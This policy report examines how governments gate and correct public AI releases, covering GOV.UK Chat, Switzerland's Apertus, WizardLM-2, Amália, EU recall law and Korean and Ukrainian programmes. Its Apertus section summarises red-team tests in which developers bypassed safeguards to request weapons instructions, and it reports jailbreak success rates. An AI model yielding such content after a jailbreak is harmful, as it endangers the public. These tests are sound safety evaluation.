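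The links are the main protection against a wrong answer, and they make checking easier than in most chatbots, except for some disabled users. The app's March 2026 accessibility statement says that people who navigate Android phones with an external keyboard can't select individual links in the chatbot's responses, according to Computer Weekly's *Gov.uk chatbot makes government services faster to access*. At launch, the government had not confirmed a fix.

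GDS is better placed than many operators to correct mistakes afterwards, because it keeps questions and answers for 12 months and users can see their own conversations for 90 days. If it discovered that the chatbot had been leaving out the childcare limit, it could search for the affected answers and place a correction beside them in the app, though it has not said whether it would.

#### Testing for missing conditions

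Testers who use a random sample of questions will find few errors like the one about childcare, since most parents earn far less than £100,000. They can find these errors more efficiently by listing the limits, deadlines and exclusions in the official guidance and writing questions about cases just inside and just outside each one. For tax-free childcare, they could ask about incomes of £99,000, £100,000 and £101,000, then add savings interest or a pension contribution. An answer would fail if it left out a condition that could change the result, even if everything in it was true.

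GDS avoids repairs aimed at single questions because the chatbot covers too many pages for that to work. This is a sensible rule for repairs, but specific test questions are still useful because they can show whether a general improvement works in cases where mistakes have serious consequences.

The reviewers may already have much of the evidence. If 10 percent of the 1,338 answers from the app trial were inaccurate, GDS has about 134 examples. A specialist who spent three minutes on each could sort them by possible harm in about seven hours. Publishing the results would be more informative to the public than a more precise accuracy score.

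### Whether 90 percent was a pass mark

GDS has published no minimum accuracy figure for launch. Early in the project, an official said that an unmoderated service would need "very high levels of accuracy" but gave no number, according to UKAuthority's *GDS works on generative AI bot for GOV.UK*. GDS judged the 2023 version not accurate enough, without saying what level of accuracy would be sufficient. In March 2026 it reported 90 percent accuracy and said the findings made it confident enough to widen access.

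GDS may have had an internal threshold, though the public evidence suggests that it saw the 90 percent result first and then accepted it. The 2023 test did work as a gate, because GDS kept the chatbot from the public when its accuracy was poor. But nobody outside GDS can tell whether a result of 85 percent would have stopped the 2026 launch.

GDS defended the 90 percent figure mainly by comparison, saying that it was in line with industry benchmarks and that GOV.UK Chat did better on government questions than widely used commercial assistants. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, also found errors of omission in general models. One model told a small charity to follow the standard deadline for personal tax returns without asking about the charity's legal form, which determines which return it files and when.

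This is a good argument for launching. According to Ofcom figures that GDS quotes, 54 percent of British adults say they use AI tools, so many people would otherwise put the same questions to a less reliable chatbot. But they may check that chatbot's answers more carefully than those of an official service. In 2023, GDS found that the GOV.UK name led some users to dismiss the risk of mistakes.

Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government and data, told The Times that GDS had tested the chatbot almost to destruction, and that it was "much more accurate than the human context". GDS has published no comparison with human advisers. Bearing & Course Advisory, which quotes both remarks, objects that an adviser can ask for more information, look at a person's records or pass a difficult case to a colleague. A fair trial would put the same few hundred questions to the chatbot and to a helpline,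 let both ask for details, and have specialists grade the answers without knowing which came from the chatbot.

The official announcement, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, also promised more than the tests supported. It offered "clear, reliable answers instantly", but *About GOV.UK Chat* (2025) describes an experimental tool that can confidently provide false information. Someone who read only the announcement would have had little reason to open the links.

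On balance, GDS had enough evidence to offer the chatbot as an option alongside the helplines and ordinary pages. It has much less evidence for sending callers to the chatbot instead of an adviser, and an error rate that is tolerable in an optional experiment may be too high for that use. The government suggests that the chatbot could answer up to half of callers' questions, and some of its call centres take about 100,000 calls a day. If 50,000 of those questions went to the chatbot, it would answer about 44,000 at the rates from the pilots, and around 4,400 of those answers would be inaccurate or incomplete. At the 300 questions a day of the soft launch, the same rates give about 26 such answers a day.

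### Service assessments and the missing withdrawal criterion

Britain already has a gate for new digital services, called a service assessment. A panel assesses a team's work against the fourteen points of the government's Service Standard and rates each point red, amber or green. The CPS, the public prosecution service for England and Wales, says that in its own version a service can move to the next phase with green or amber ratings. The team has three months to deal with anything rated amber, and the panel must reassess anything rated red.

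No such report on GOV.UK Chat appears to be public, although the government publishes many of them, including some on the Government Digital Service's (GDS) own products. *Service Standard reports* lists assessments of services for travellers, taxpayers and benefit claimants. The *GOV.UK Forms beta assessment report* gave that GDS tool an amber rating in April 2024. In 2016 a panel cleared GDS's online manual for a public beta, and the *Service Manual* assessment praised the team for seeking out its most sceptical users.

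An assessment might have missed the childcare answer. The CPS's panels meet for two to three hours, which is long enough to question a team but not to grade hundreds of replies. A panel could still have asked what accuracy the team required, whether keyboard users could open the links, and who had tried to prove the chatbot wrong. A published report would also have shown whether anyone outside the team agreed that it was ready.

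The UK AI Security Institute tested the chatbot before launch. The tests GDS describes covered safety and resistance to manipulation, so they would not show whether an answer about capital gains tax was complete.

GDS's transparency record is more informative than anything New York or the White House published about their chatbots. It names the model, lists the Director of Products and Services as the post responsible for the service, and explains how GDS handles personal data. But in June 2026, a month after the official launch, the record still described a four-week test for up to 2,000 people, after which GDS would remove access. It did not show which version of Claude was answering the public.

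GDS has not published any criterion for withdrawing GOV.UK Chat. The transparency record lists inaccurate answers as a risk and describes how the team reduces them, but sets no error rate at which GDS would close or restrict the service. GDS also has not published an accuracy figure based on conversations since the official launch. In its August 2026 post, GDS still calls the chatbot experimental and promises improvements, starting with help for people who don't know what to ask.

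At 300 questions a day and three minutes per answer, two specialists could have graded every reply during the soft launch. GDS could also suspend answers on one topic without closing the whole chatbot, because its software already sorts questions before answering them. For example, if graders found two answers in a week that left out the childcare income limit, GDS could send all questions about tax-free childcare to the official page until it had fixed the fault, while the chatbot kept answering questions about driving licences. GDS could publish a rule like this before it starts testing the chatbot on the GOV.UK website, which it planned to do later in 2026.

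## Apertus and the release of weights that cannot be recalled

The Government Digital Service can close GOV.UK Chat at any time, but the developers of Apertus, Switzerland's publicly funded model, cannot recall the weights they published for anyone to download in September 2025. *One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?* (Ibrahim, 2026) reports that the weights passed four million downloads within a year. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since one organisation may fetch the same files many times. Oleg Lavrovsky, who leads the Apertus community, knew of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 adapted versions, but nobody has a full list.

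Two universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. It comes in two sizes, 8 billion and 70 billion weights, each with a base and an instruct model.

### What the developers tested

Anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to remove the refusals its developers added. The technical report *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the reason the developers did not try to make the models resist jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safeguards. They concentrated instead on the training data. In nine languages, they removed the 5 percent of web documents that their software rated most toxic. They also replaced email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers with markers, but did not search for names, postal addresses or telephone numbers.

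The team then compared the instruct models with others, including Meta's Llama 3.3, which has open weights, and OLMo 2, which comes from an American non-profit that also publishes its training data.

| Test (percent) | Better if | Apertus 70B | Apertus 8B | Llama 3.3 70B | OLMo 2 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about Switzerland, in five languages | Higher | 67.2 | 63.1 | 74.3 | 62.2 |
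| Regional knowledge, in 44 languages | Higher | 58.2 | 54.3 | 71.9 | 52.9 |
| School mathematics problems | Higher | 74.6 | 61.6 | 84.0 | 89.5 |
| Harmful requests made directly | Lower | 10.3 | 16.2 | 24.7 | 9.7 |
| Harmful requests using known jailbreaks | Lower | 36.2 | 39.0 | 41.6 | 25.1 |
| Recognising implied insults and prejudice | Higher | 70.3 | 80.2 | 87.4 | 78.0 |

The larger Apertus model got about a third of the multiple-choice questions about Switzerland wrong, and Llama did better. Apertus beat Llama at translating Romansh, Switzerland's smallest national language. On BLEU, a 100-point measure of how closely a translation matches a human one, Apertus scored 44.7 and Llama 35.6 when translating the standard written form of Romansh into German. Apertus was much weaker at translating from German into Romansh. For Sursilvan, a regional variety, it scored 37.3 into German and 15.2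 from German, although scores for different target languages aren't strictly comparable. An office could use Apertus to read letters in Sursilvan, but should have a speaker check any Sursilvan text before the office sends it out.

Most of the safety tests were in English only. The one multilingual test covered 12 languages, including Arabic, Korean and Serbian, but none of Switzerland's national languages (German, French, Italian and Romansh). The larger model's results varied little between those 12 languages, which is mildly reassuring about untested ones. Still, a Swiss sponsor could not tell from these scores how safely its model behaved in any national language.

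The team also tested for some dangers by hand. After bypassing the model's safeguards, they asked it for instructions for making chemical, biological and other indiscriminate weapons. The answers named some worrying ingredients but were no more useful than sources people could already find quickly. Apertus generally refused to confirm dangerous medical beliefs, but did worse in languages with less training data. The team still let the release go ahead because other open-weight models performed significantly worse.

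That comparison is a good argument about deliberate misuse, since a malicious user could download one of the other models. It is less convincing when a user sincerely asks whether bleach cures a virus, because that user may trust a model from two well-known universities more than the alternatives. The team found nothing that "would have warranted the delay of the model release", but apparently had no pass mark for deciding when to delay.

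The Apertus safety advisory warns of invented facts and toxic answers, and tells users to deploy the model only after adapting it to their purpose and testing it further. Some early users still expected a rival to ChatGPT and called Apertus "unusable". Liip, a Zurich digital agency, largely followed the advisory's approach. It put version 1.5 into an experimental edition of its city information service one day after release, but by September 2026 it had not used Apertus in any client's project because it did not think the model was ready.

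Version 1.5 came out in July 2026 and can also process images and audio. Its developers added safety tests, including one that covers German, French and Italian. But they published the weights before the detailed results, which they promised within weeks. The technical report, *Apertus 1.5* (2026), appeared in October, too late for an outside reviewer who found a serious problem to stop the release.

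### Hosted copies and downloaded copies

At launch, professionals could use Apertus through the telecoms company Swisscom or download it. Public AI also runs a public chat site, where the smaller version 1.5 model was available without a login (*With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland*, 2026). The developers recommend a system prompt for chatbots that includes a summary of their charter of values. A host can keep this prompt in place for every user, whereas anyone who downloads the model can delete it.

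Hosts can also collect evidence about faults. Netzwoche's *Schweizer KI Apertus und Protons KI-Assistent Lumo spannen zusammen* (2026) reports that the Apertus team will receive voluntary feedback from users of an assistant run by Proton, a Swiss privacy company. Copies that people run on their own servers send no data back, so the team set up a public page where those users can report bad answers. This works only if someone notices a fault and reports it.

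### The output filter

Apertus's developers planned one way to correct copies they no longer controlled. In the use policy for the first version, quoted in the forum thread *Apertus*, they promised a regularly updated file based on people's requests to delete their personal data. Downloaders were to fetch the file every six months and use it to remove that data from the model's answers.

The file was to contain hashes, which are short codes that a computer calculates from text. The same text always produces the same hash, but the only practical way to get from the hash back to the text is to guess. Suppose Anna Keller discovers that Apertus gives out her mobile number. She writes to the developers, who add the number's hash to the file. Before showing an answer, an operator's software hashes any telephone numbers in it and deletes those whose hashes are in the file. The developers can do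 this without publishing a list of numbers that people want to hide.

Telephone numbers are easy to guess. Switzerland has only tens of millions of possible mobile numbers, and a laptop could hash them all within minutes to see which are on the list. A secret key would normally prevent this, but every downloader would need the key to run the filter.

Names cause different problems. A filter for "Anna Keller" would miss "A. Keller" and "the Keller who owns the bakery in Chur", but it would delete the name of every other Anna Keller. It could not catch a false accusation that the model words differently each time. The canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate documents, including those of its migration office. If Keller's name were on the list, the filter would also remove it from the translation of her own residence permit, unless the canton exempted names that appear in the original document.

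Keller could also have to wait almost a year for a downloader's copy to stop giving out her number, if the developers updated the file every six months and the downloader fetched it every six months. A hosted service could block the number the same day.

The filter's main weakness is that people must choose to use it. The weights run equally well without it, and somebody looking for Keller's number would leave it off. Under the use policy, each downloader is treated as an "independent controller", legally responsible for the personal data it processes, which gives responsible organisations a reason to use the filter. Ticino's lawyers would probably insist on it, but a hobbyist may never hear of it.

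The filter never seems to have appeared. The first version's model card, Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus-70B-2509*, still included the line "Currently no output filter is provided" in July 2026, ten months after the release.

#### New weights instead of a filter

The card for version 1.5, the Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus-v1.5-8B*, describes a different plan. The developers will respond to deletion requests by updating the filters on their training data, and will release new weights at least twice a year. They strongly advise users to install the new weights every six months.

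This could correct more than a list of hashes can, because it changes what the model has learned. But the developers made version 1.5 by training version 1.0 on another 2 trillion to 4 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), so removing Keller's number from the new text doesn't remove what the model learned from the original 15 trillion. The extra training might make the model less likely to reproduce her number, but the developers would have to prompt the new version for the number to find out.

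The first version's training method gives her some protection. The developers excluded scattered tokens from learning so that the model would not memorise passages word for word. To test this, they planted 10,672 passages from old books in the training data, some of them 128 times, and the model could closely reproduce only 22. Those 22 came from famous works, such as Shakespeare's plays, that also appeared elsewhere in the data with slightly different formatting. The model is therefore unlikely to reproduce a private telephone number that appeared on one web page, but the risk may be greater for a number that many business directories have copied in different layouts.

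Switching to new weights also takes downloaders much more work than applying a filter file. An organisation that has adapted Apertus must repeat the adaptation, and a public service must put the new version through its own release gate. If that means grading about 3,000 answers, a specialist needs nearly four working weeks each time. Many organisations will understandably keep the version they have already tested.

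### What Microsoft achieved by deleting WizardLM-2

In April 2024 a Microsoft research group in Beijing published the weights of WizardLM-2, a language model, and removed them within hours. Microsoft required its Deployment Safety Board to approve models before publication, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers*. The team apologised and said it had "accidentally missed" the toxicity test. It said it had not released a model for months and did not know the new procedure.

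People had already downloaded the model, and 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reported that copies were soon all over the internet. The hosting company OctoAI put the model online almost as soon as it was released and later published its own toxicity results.

With the deletion, Microsoft stopped distributing an untested model, and careful users could infer that something was wrong. But the deletion did little to stop anyone who wanted a copy, and it removed the official page, the natural place to post test results or a warning.

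Microsoft had a release gate, but the researchers could publish without passing it. A sponsor can easily prevent this mistake by giving the password for the public download page only to the person who signs the go/no-go decision.

### Portugal's Amália

Portugal developed Amália, a model for European Portuguese, in 18 months for €5.5 million, according to INESC TEC's *Portugal’s new large language model unveiled*. The government presented a base version in September 2025 and published the final version on 1 July 2026.

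An earlier version went to a narrower group first. NOVA FCT (2025), a science faculty involved in the project, reported in October that people could use the then-current version through IAedu, an education platform run by Portugal's science foundation. This order is safer than publishing immediately, because the foundation could have closed access if users had found a serious fault. But no published account appears to describe what those users found or what the developers changed as a result. The nine months may have worked as a staged deployment, or may just have been the time needed to finish the model.

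The developers did build tests suited to Amália's purpose. *AMALIA* (Simplício et al., 2026) describes four sets of questions on European Portuguese, including checks for bias towards Brazilian usage. Amália did substantially better than other models on these tests and about as well as strong competitors on translated standard tests.

Portugal also avoided Lucie's mistake of presenting a research model as a public chatbot. It offered Amália to institutions and companies as a base for their own applications, as Goncalves reported for Reuters. Planned uses include services on the government website gov.pt. Each service will need its own tests, since a model that writes good European Portuguese can still give the wrong tax return deadline.

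### What EU law can require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models offered in the EU, including those from Swiss universities. Developers must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for respecting copyright and publish a summary of the training data. These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, a month before Apertus came out.

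Developers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties if they publish the weights and information about the model's design and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model. They must still have the copyright policy and publish the summary. The Swiss National AI Institute (2026) published a summary for Apertus 1.5. The AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, graded it C for transparency and C+ for usefulness in *Apertus v1.5* (2026), mainly because it omitted details about how the developers had collected text from websites. The group had given the summary for the first version an A and an A+.

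The open-source exemption does not cover models with "systemic risk". Their developers must also test for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold as having it.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues estimate that training the larger Apertus model took 6.74 × 10²⁴ calculations, about two-thirds of the threshold. Version 1.5 added 2 trillion tokens to the original 15 trillion. At the same amount of computation per token, the total would be about 7.6 × 10²⁴. A model of this size would reach the threshold at roughly 22 trillion tokens, so a future Apertus could lose the exemption.

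Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to require a developer to restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it from the market or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's power also applies to models covered by the open-source exemption.

#### What a recall could reach

The Act defines recall only for AI systems, the finished products that people use. Recalling a system means getting it back, taking it out of service or disabling it. Nobody can do this to every copy of a released weights file. A regulator could reasonably demand the following steps, though none would be enough alone.

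| Step | What it would reach | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the official downloads | People who have not yet downloaded the model | Every existing copy |
| Ask websites to remove other people's uploads | Copies that are easy to find | Private machines and uncooperative sites |
| Email registered downloaders | Organisations willing to stop or switch versions | People who got the weights from someone else |
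| Ask hosts to switch the model off | Users of public chat sites and company services | Organisations running their own copies |
| Have national authorities act against products built on the model | Companies selling those products in the EU | Private users and most use outside the EU |

The third step is possible for Apertus 1.5 because people must share an email address and username before downloading it. The developers can't force them to stop using the model, but could warn them about a dangerous flaw, provided the developers keep the contact list up to date and have a safer version to offer.

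However, they cannot cancel the licence, because Apertus uses Apache 2.0, which grants permission irrevocably. According to the forum thread on the use policy, someone who receives a copy from another user also need not accept the policy.

### Public money and the only gate the sponsor controls

The best argument for publishing weights is that taxpayers have already paid for them. At $2 to $3 per chip-hour, the main training run of the larger Apertus model would have cost $12 million to $18 million. Ticino could hardly have spent that much on translating documents, but it can run the finished model in its own offices. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* reports that a Basel newsroom uses the model to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. Singapore, another public sponsor, has adapted the model for Southeast Asian languages.

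Open publication also makes outside checks easier. Ibrahim (2025), in *Swiss AI shows bias despite transparency efforts*, reported that Apertus reproduces biases found in commercial systems. A host may change its model before researchers can repeat a test, but with published weights an auditor can examine exactly the same version a year later. The Next Web's *Portugal open-sources Amália, its first national AI model* argues that a government planning to use a model in citizen services and naval decisions needs this ability to audit it.

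Although the sponsor cannot recall published weights, their permanence makes rollback easier for the organisations that use the model. The supplier of a rented model may retire the version a department tested, whereas Ticino can keep a working version of Apertus for as long as it likes and return to it whenever an update fails.

A sponsor has to find the worst faults before it publishes the weights. Afterward, it can close its own chat site, as Linagora did while leaving Lucie's weights online, but it can only advise everyone else. Ibrahim (2026) reports in *Switzerland's open AI model could help guard the web* that open models such as Apertus can help people defend against cyberattacks and also help criminals carry them out.

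So far Apertus has probably added little to that danger. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses it, estimated that the first version was about two years behind the best American models, and criminals could already download stronger models. But this reasoning holds only while Apertus stays behind, and its developers are working to catch up. Each new version therefore needs to be assessed for misuse risk, even if the previous one caused no trouble.

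The sponsor also loses little by waiting, because of this gap. A model that is already two years behind will be almost as useful after another three months, during which outsiders can use a hosted copy and read the test results. Apertus 1.5 would have reached Ticino in October instead of July, and the canton already had a working translator.

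## South Korea's and Ukraine's national model programmes

South Korea plans to open a free chatbot to its whole population on 15 December 2026, less than five months after officials briefed companies on the rules. Ukraine has postponed its national model, Siaivo, three times and now hopes to release a test version in January 2027. The Swiss could have delayed Apertus 1.5 by three months with little harm, but in South Korea and Ukraine, the harm from a delay depends on what people can use in the meantime and what the developers do with the extra time.

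The South Korean state lends chips to companies, which build the models and run the public services. In Ukraine, the telecoms company Kyivstar is funding and building the national model, Siaivo, and will then hand it over to the state.

### The Korean contest

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT launched a contest in June 2025 to produce a national model with at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading ones, according to Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*. The ministry initially chose five teams and has since eliminated some contestants. Each remaining team gets about 1,000 chips for the second half of 2026, which would cost 40 billion won (about $30 million) to rent, as 안 (2026) reported in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*.

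Four teams competed in the second round, which ended in August 2026. Benchmarks counted for 40 of the 100 points: 25 from the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a private testing firm, and 15 from tests by the National Information Society Agency, a public body. Experts could give up to 35 points, professional AI users 15 and a panel of ordinary citizens 10. None of the five components is called a safety test, though the experts or the agency may have considered safety in their scoring.

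The index scores below come from Lee (2026), *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, and the points come from 최, 안 and 서 (2026), *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개*.

| Team | Intelligence Index score | Benchmarks (of 40) | Experts (of 35) | Users (of 25) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom | 35 | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
| Upstage | 37 | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 31 | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
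| Motif | 47 | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

The ministry eliminated Motif, a start-up, even though its model had the best index score. Motif objected, but in October only the other three teams remained.

Ryu Je-myung, the vice-minister who announced the result, said that no single category had been decisive. The detailed scores, which the ministry published nine days later at Motif's request, suggest that the category scored by users was decisive. Without the users' 25 points, Motif would have had 51.7 points, just behind Upstage on 51.8, and LG would have come last with 50.1.

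The citizen panel was new in this round. About 1,400 people applied, and the ministry drew 200 at random. Some had conflicts of interest and others never sent in their answers, which left 185. Ryu said the panel's ten points did not change who advanced.

The ministry evidently did not use its target of 95 percent of the world's best model's performance as a pass mark. On this index, all three winners scored below Motif's Korean model, which was eliminated. Upstage reached 79 percent of Motif's score, SK Telecom 74 percent and LG 66 percent.

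The ministry wants industry and public bodies to adopt these models, and an official said it had given practical usefulness more weight for that reason, with the teams' agreement. That is a good reason to count usability, but the users' scores reflect which models people liked working with, so they don't measure how often a model would give a pensioner the wrong deadline.

#### What test scores cannot show

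Some people in the Korean AI industry suspected contestants of training their models for the benchmarks. 서 (2026) reports in *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토* that an American data company had approached teams in July, offering data and methods that would raise particular scores. Artificial Analysis told the ministry it had found no sign of systematic memorisation, and the ministry did not change the scores. Critics replied that the firm sees only a model's answers, which can't reveal what the developers trained it on.

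The same difficulty affects the contest's independence rule, which requires each team to train its model from scratch rather than start from someone else's. To check this, reviewers need the training records and the weights. The rule makes sense for a government that wants to depend less on foreign suppliers, but a model that meets it can still give wrong answers on subjects such as tax.

*독파모 3차 평가 어떻게* (서, 2026) collected suggestions from several Korean academics and industry specialists for improving the third round. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University would limit a foreign index to a pass-or-fail test or 20 to 30 percent of the marks, because otherwise the national budget is spent on climbing a foreign ranking. Lee also wants the ministry to measure usability with figures that others can reproduce, such as response times and running costs. Park Seung-hee, a software executive, pointed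 out that users' opinions depend partly on the interface and search tools around a model, so the ministry should record exactly which version and system they tried.

### How a fixed target goes out of date

Suppose the leading model scores 60 on an index when a team starts work. The team aims for 95 percent of that score, which is 57, and reaches it nine months later. If the leading model then scores 72, the new model has only 79 percent of the leader's score. To reach 95 percent, it would have needed 68.4, a figure nobody could have known at the start.

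The tests can also become outdated. During the second round, developers elsewhere turned to harder reasoning, programming and agents (models that carry out tasks with little supervision). In August the science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, said the evaluation system was "lagging behind global standards". His ministry then announced a "moving target" for the third round, which it would agree with the three teams, according to 서 (2026), *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"*.

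By late September the ministry was reportedly reviewing whether to hold the final round at all. Han Dong-hoon, an independent member of parliament, criticised the explanation that AI had changed, since American and Chinese models had already been improving when the government designed the contest. His criticism is fair, because the government could have expected in 2025 that models would keep improving, even though the pace was hard to predict.

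In October the government decided to continue the contest but shift its focus towards models for particular industries. Nam (2026) reported in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that the government will also put 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) into a separate project to build a more powerful model, starting in 2027. The project includes 10,000 new chips, and companies must match the state's investment. The contest's two finalists can join it or keep adapting their own models for industry. Nam expected the ministry to choose the finalists by the end of 2026, but Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, gives February 2027. Bae now says the contest aims to get closer to the open-weight models that people use worldwide, a more modest goal than reaching 95 percent of the best models' performance.

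When a government is choosing which teams to fund, it is reasonable to set a target that moves with the leading model's performance, because the money should go to teams that can keep up. But a release gate needs fixed limits on harm. If a chatbot gives one claimant in 1,000 the wrong deadline, those claimants lose the same amount of money however well the leading model performs.

Expressing a model's score as a percentage of the leader's can also hide a large difference in errors. If the leading model answers 97 percent of benefits questions correctly, a model with 95 percent of its score answers about 92 percent correctly and makes more than two and a half times as many mistakes.

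### What stands between the contest and the free chatbot

The free nationwide chatbot belongs to a separate scheme called AI for All. The ministry chose three groups of companies, led by SK Telecom, Kakao and KT, to run competing services. Only SK Telecom also leads one of the three teams left in the contest, which had earlier turned Kakao down. Korean models that meet the contest's independence rules must do at least half of the work in each service, but these can include models from eliminated teams, according to 안 (2026), in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스*.

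The plan called for trial versions in September and a full launch in December. In July an official conceded that the schedule was tight but said the companies would build on existing models. Each company could choose how many people to admit to its trial. *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시* (송, 2026) reported that, as of 1 December, only people connected with the services had access. The next day the ministry said each company was doing a final review of its own service, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under gov't-led project to be launched on Dec. 15* (2026).

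Those reviews are the only checks the ministry has described for the last two weeks. It does not appear to have published a minimum accuracy, a limit on severe errors or plans for a stage between this small group and a population of 51 million. Bae has said the services reach 90 percent of the performance of foreign companies' paid versions, but the reports of his remarks don't mention which test he meant.

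South Korea has an AI Safety Institute that could check the companies' work. *AI 위험 검증 강화하는 주요국* (김, 2026) reports that the institute had only six technical evaluators in September. *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다* (이, 2026) reports that it had kept its results on models private from its founding in 2024 until June, when it promised to publish more. Six people could still do a useful amount. Grading 2,995 answers from each of the three services at three minutes per answer would take about 450 hours, or two working weeks for all six. They would need help from specialists in benefits and tax, and would have to postpone their other work.

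#### User numbers as a measure of quality

When asked how the ministry would judge the services, the official said that users' experience matters more than benchmark figures, and that people would stop using a poor service. He thought that, after an annual review, the ministry might replace a company that had very few users.

User numbers can show that a chatbot is slow or unhelpful, but neither they nor user ratings can identify wrong answers that people believe. A year is also too long to leave a dangerous fault in place.

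President Lee Jae-myung has proposed a "data dividend" that would reward people for using the service more. He argued that the service improves with use, so people should share in the gains, and that citizens could act as its testers. If the government pays people to use a chatbot, user numbers will be an even weaker measure of its quality. It would be better to pay them for reporting errors that a specialist confirms.

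#### Three services and a gradual expansion

The Korean plan is safer because the companies will add functions in steps and Bae does not expect the finished form until the end of 2027. Eventually an agent is supposed to tell people about benefits they could claim, check whether they qualify and apply for them. A mistake in an application is worse than a mistake in a chat, so the ministry could hold back the application function until the simpler ones have proved reliable.

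Having three services also means the public can switch to another if one company has to close its chatbot, provided the remaining two have enough capacity. In July the ministry proposed giving 256 chips to the top-ranked company and 128 to each of the others. If it kept that split and the top-ranked company's service failed, the other two would have to serve everyone with half of the state's chips, unless the ministry could quickly reassign the rest or the companies had their own.

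### Why Siaivo is late

In June 2025, Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation and Kyivstar agreed to build a national model. They chose to adapt Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models. This is much faster than training a model from scratch, but the release date still moved repeatedly.

| When officials or the team gave the date | What they expected |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | A first version by December 2025 |
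| January and March 2026 | A public beta in spring 2026 |
| June 2026 | A finished model by mid-November |
| August 2026 | A test version by the end of December, open to the public in January 2027 |

The Ukrainian business site Економічна правда, in *"Сяйво" не зійшло за графіком*, attributed the missed spring date to the team's practice of first training a small model with 4 billion weights. The team uses it to practise training, testing and improving answers, because mistakes on the larger model cost much more. In March, just after the public chose the name Siaivo, a deputy minister promised an open beta within about two months, but in mid-June the team was still finishing the small model. The promise was therefore unrealistic from the start. The team missed the date rather than skip the practice stage, whereas the Phoenix executives cancelled their pilot to keep to their schedule.

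Collecting data has also been slow. The Siaivo team is gathering text from about 90 institutions, and the state archives have supplied more than 10 terabytes, with some of the material still on paper, according to InternetUA's *Від "Дії" до "Мрії"* (2026). On 9 November the project was still recruiting volunteers to compare scanned pages with the text a computer had extracted from them, according to InternetUA's *Українців запрошують долучитися до навчання національної мовної моделі «Сяйво»* (2026). Siaivo had apparently not reached the public by early December.

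#### The committee and the order of release

A committee of more than 70 specialists assesses Siaivo in four fields: language, culture and history, ethics and law, and science and technology. The members test its Ukrainian and its understanding of local context, and check for invented facts, disinformation and discriminatory answers. Digital State UA's *Ukraine Moves Toward a Sovereign AI Model* calls the committee independent. It is much larger than the groups that have assessed most national models, and if its members divided 2,995 answers among themselves, each would need about two hours. But neither account gives a pass mark or says that the committee can stop a release.

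As of January 2026, Ukraine planned to give the tested model to public bodies, researchers and civic groups, then publish it openly after further validation. Kyivstar would hand the model to the state before publication. Later uses include assistants in Diia, the government's services app, and Mriia, an education app. This order is sensible, and the handover is a natural release gate because the state can refuse a model that fails the committee's tests.

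The August timetable leaves less time for those steps. The minister, Oksana Ferchuk, wants a test version by the end of December and public access in January, according to Економічна правда's *Мінцифри планує відкрити публічний доступ до національної LLM "Сяйво"*. The committee may have only a few weeks, over the New Year holiday, to examine the finished version. Ferchuk does not expect to offer it through Diia, so the experiment would at least be separate from the app people use for official business. A hosted chat page would be safest for this first test, with the weights withheld until the later validation is complete.

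### What waiting costs

A delay to Siaivo would matter less because Ukrainians have other models to use. In August the digital ministry launched a public ranking of models by their knowledge of Ukrainian. The leaders included an ordinary version of Google's Gemma 4, the Bulgarian-built MamayLM, and Lapa, from a Ukrainian developer community, according to InternetUA's *Мінцифри сформувало рейтинг ШІ за знанням української мови* (2026). In November a blogger's ranking put Anthropic's Claude Opus first, according to the title of Компьютерное Обозрение's *Opus очолив рейтинг моделей за знанням української*. Ukrainian offices can already run the open-weight models on their own machines, which gives them some of the independence that Siaivo is meant to provide.

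Gemma's high ranking also makes Siaivo's task harder, because the adapted model has to outperform the free model it is based on. News reports differ on whether the team is using Gemma 3 or Gemma 4. Switching to Gemma 4 during the delay would have given the team a better base model, but if it stayed with Gemma 3, Siaivo will seem more dated with each further month of delay.

Економічна правда argues that if Ukraine waited until the end of the war to build its own AI, it would have to catch up from far behind. This is a persuasive reason to start the project and to work on the archives, which will also be useful for training later models. It is a weaker reason to release a particular version in January instead of April. The delay has also cost taxpayers little so far, because Kyivstar is paying for development.

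South Koreans also have alternatives. Nearly 23 million used ChatGPT in February, according to The Express Tribune's *South Korea promises free homegrown AI chatbot this year* (2026). A free service of similar quality would most help people who can't afford a subscription and people who don't know which benefits they could claim. A delay hurts both groups, and the companies lose users' questions they could learn from.

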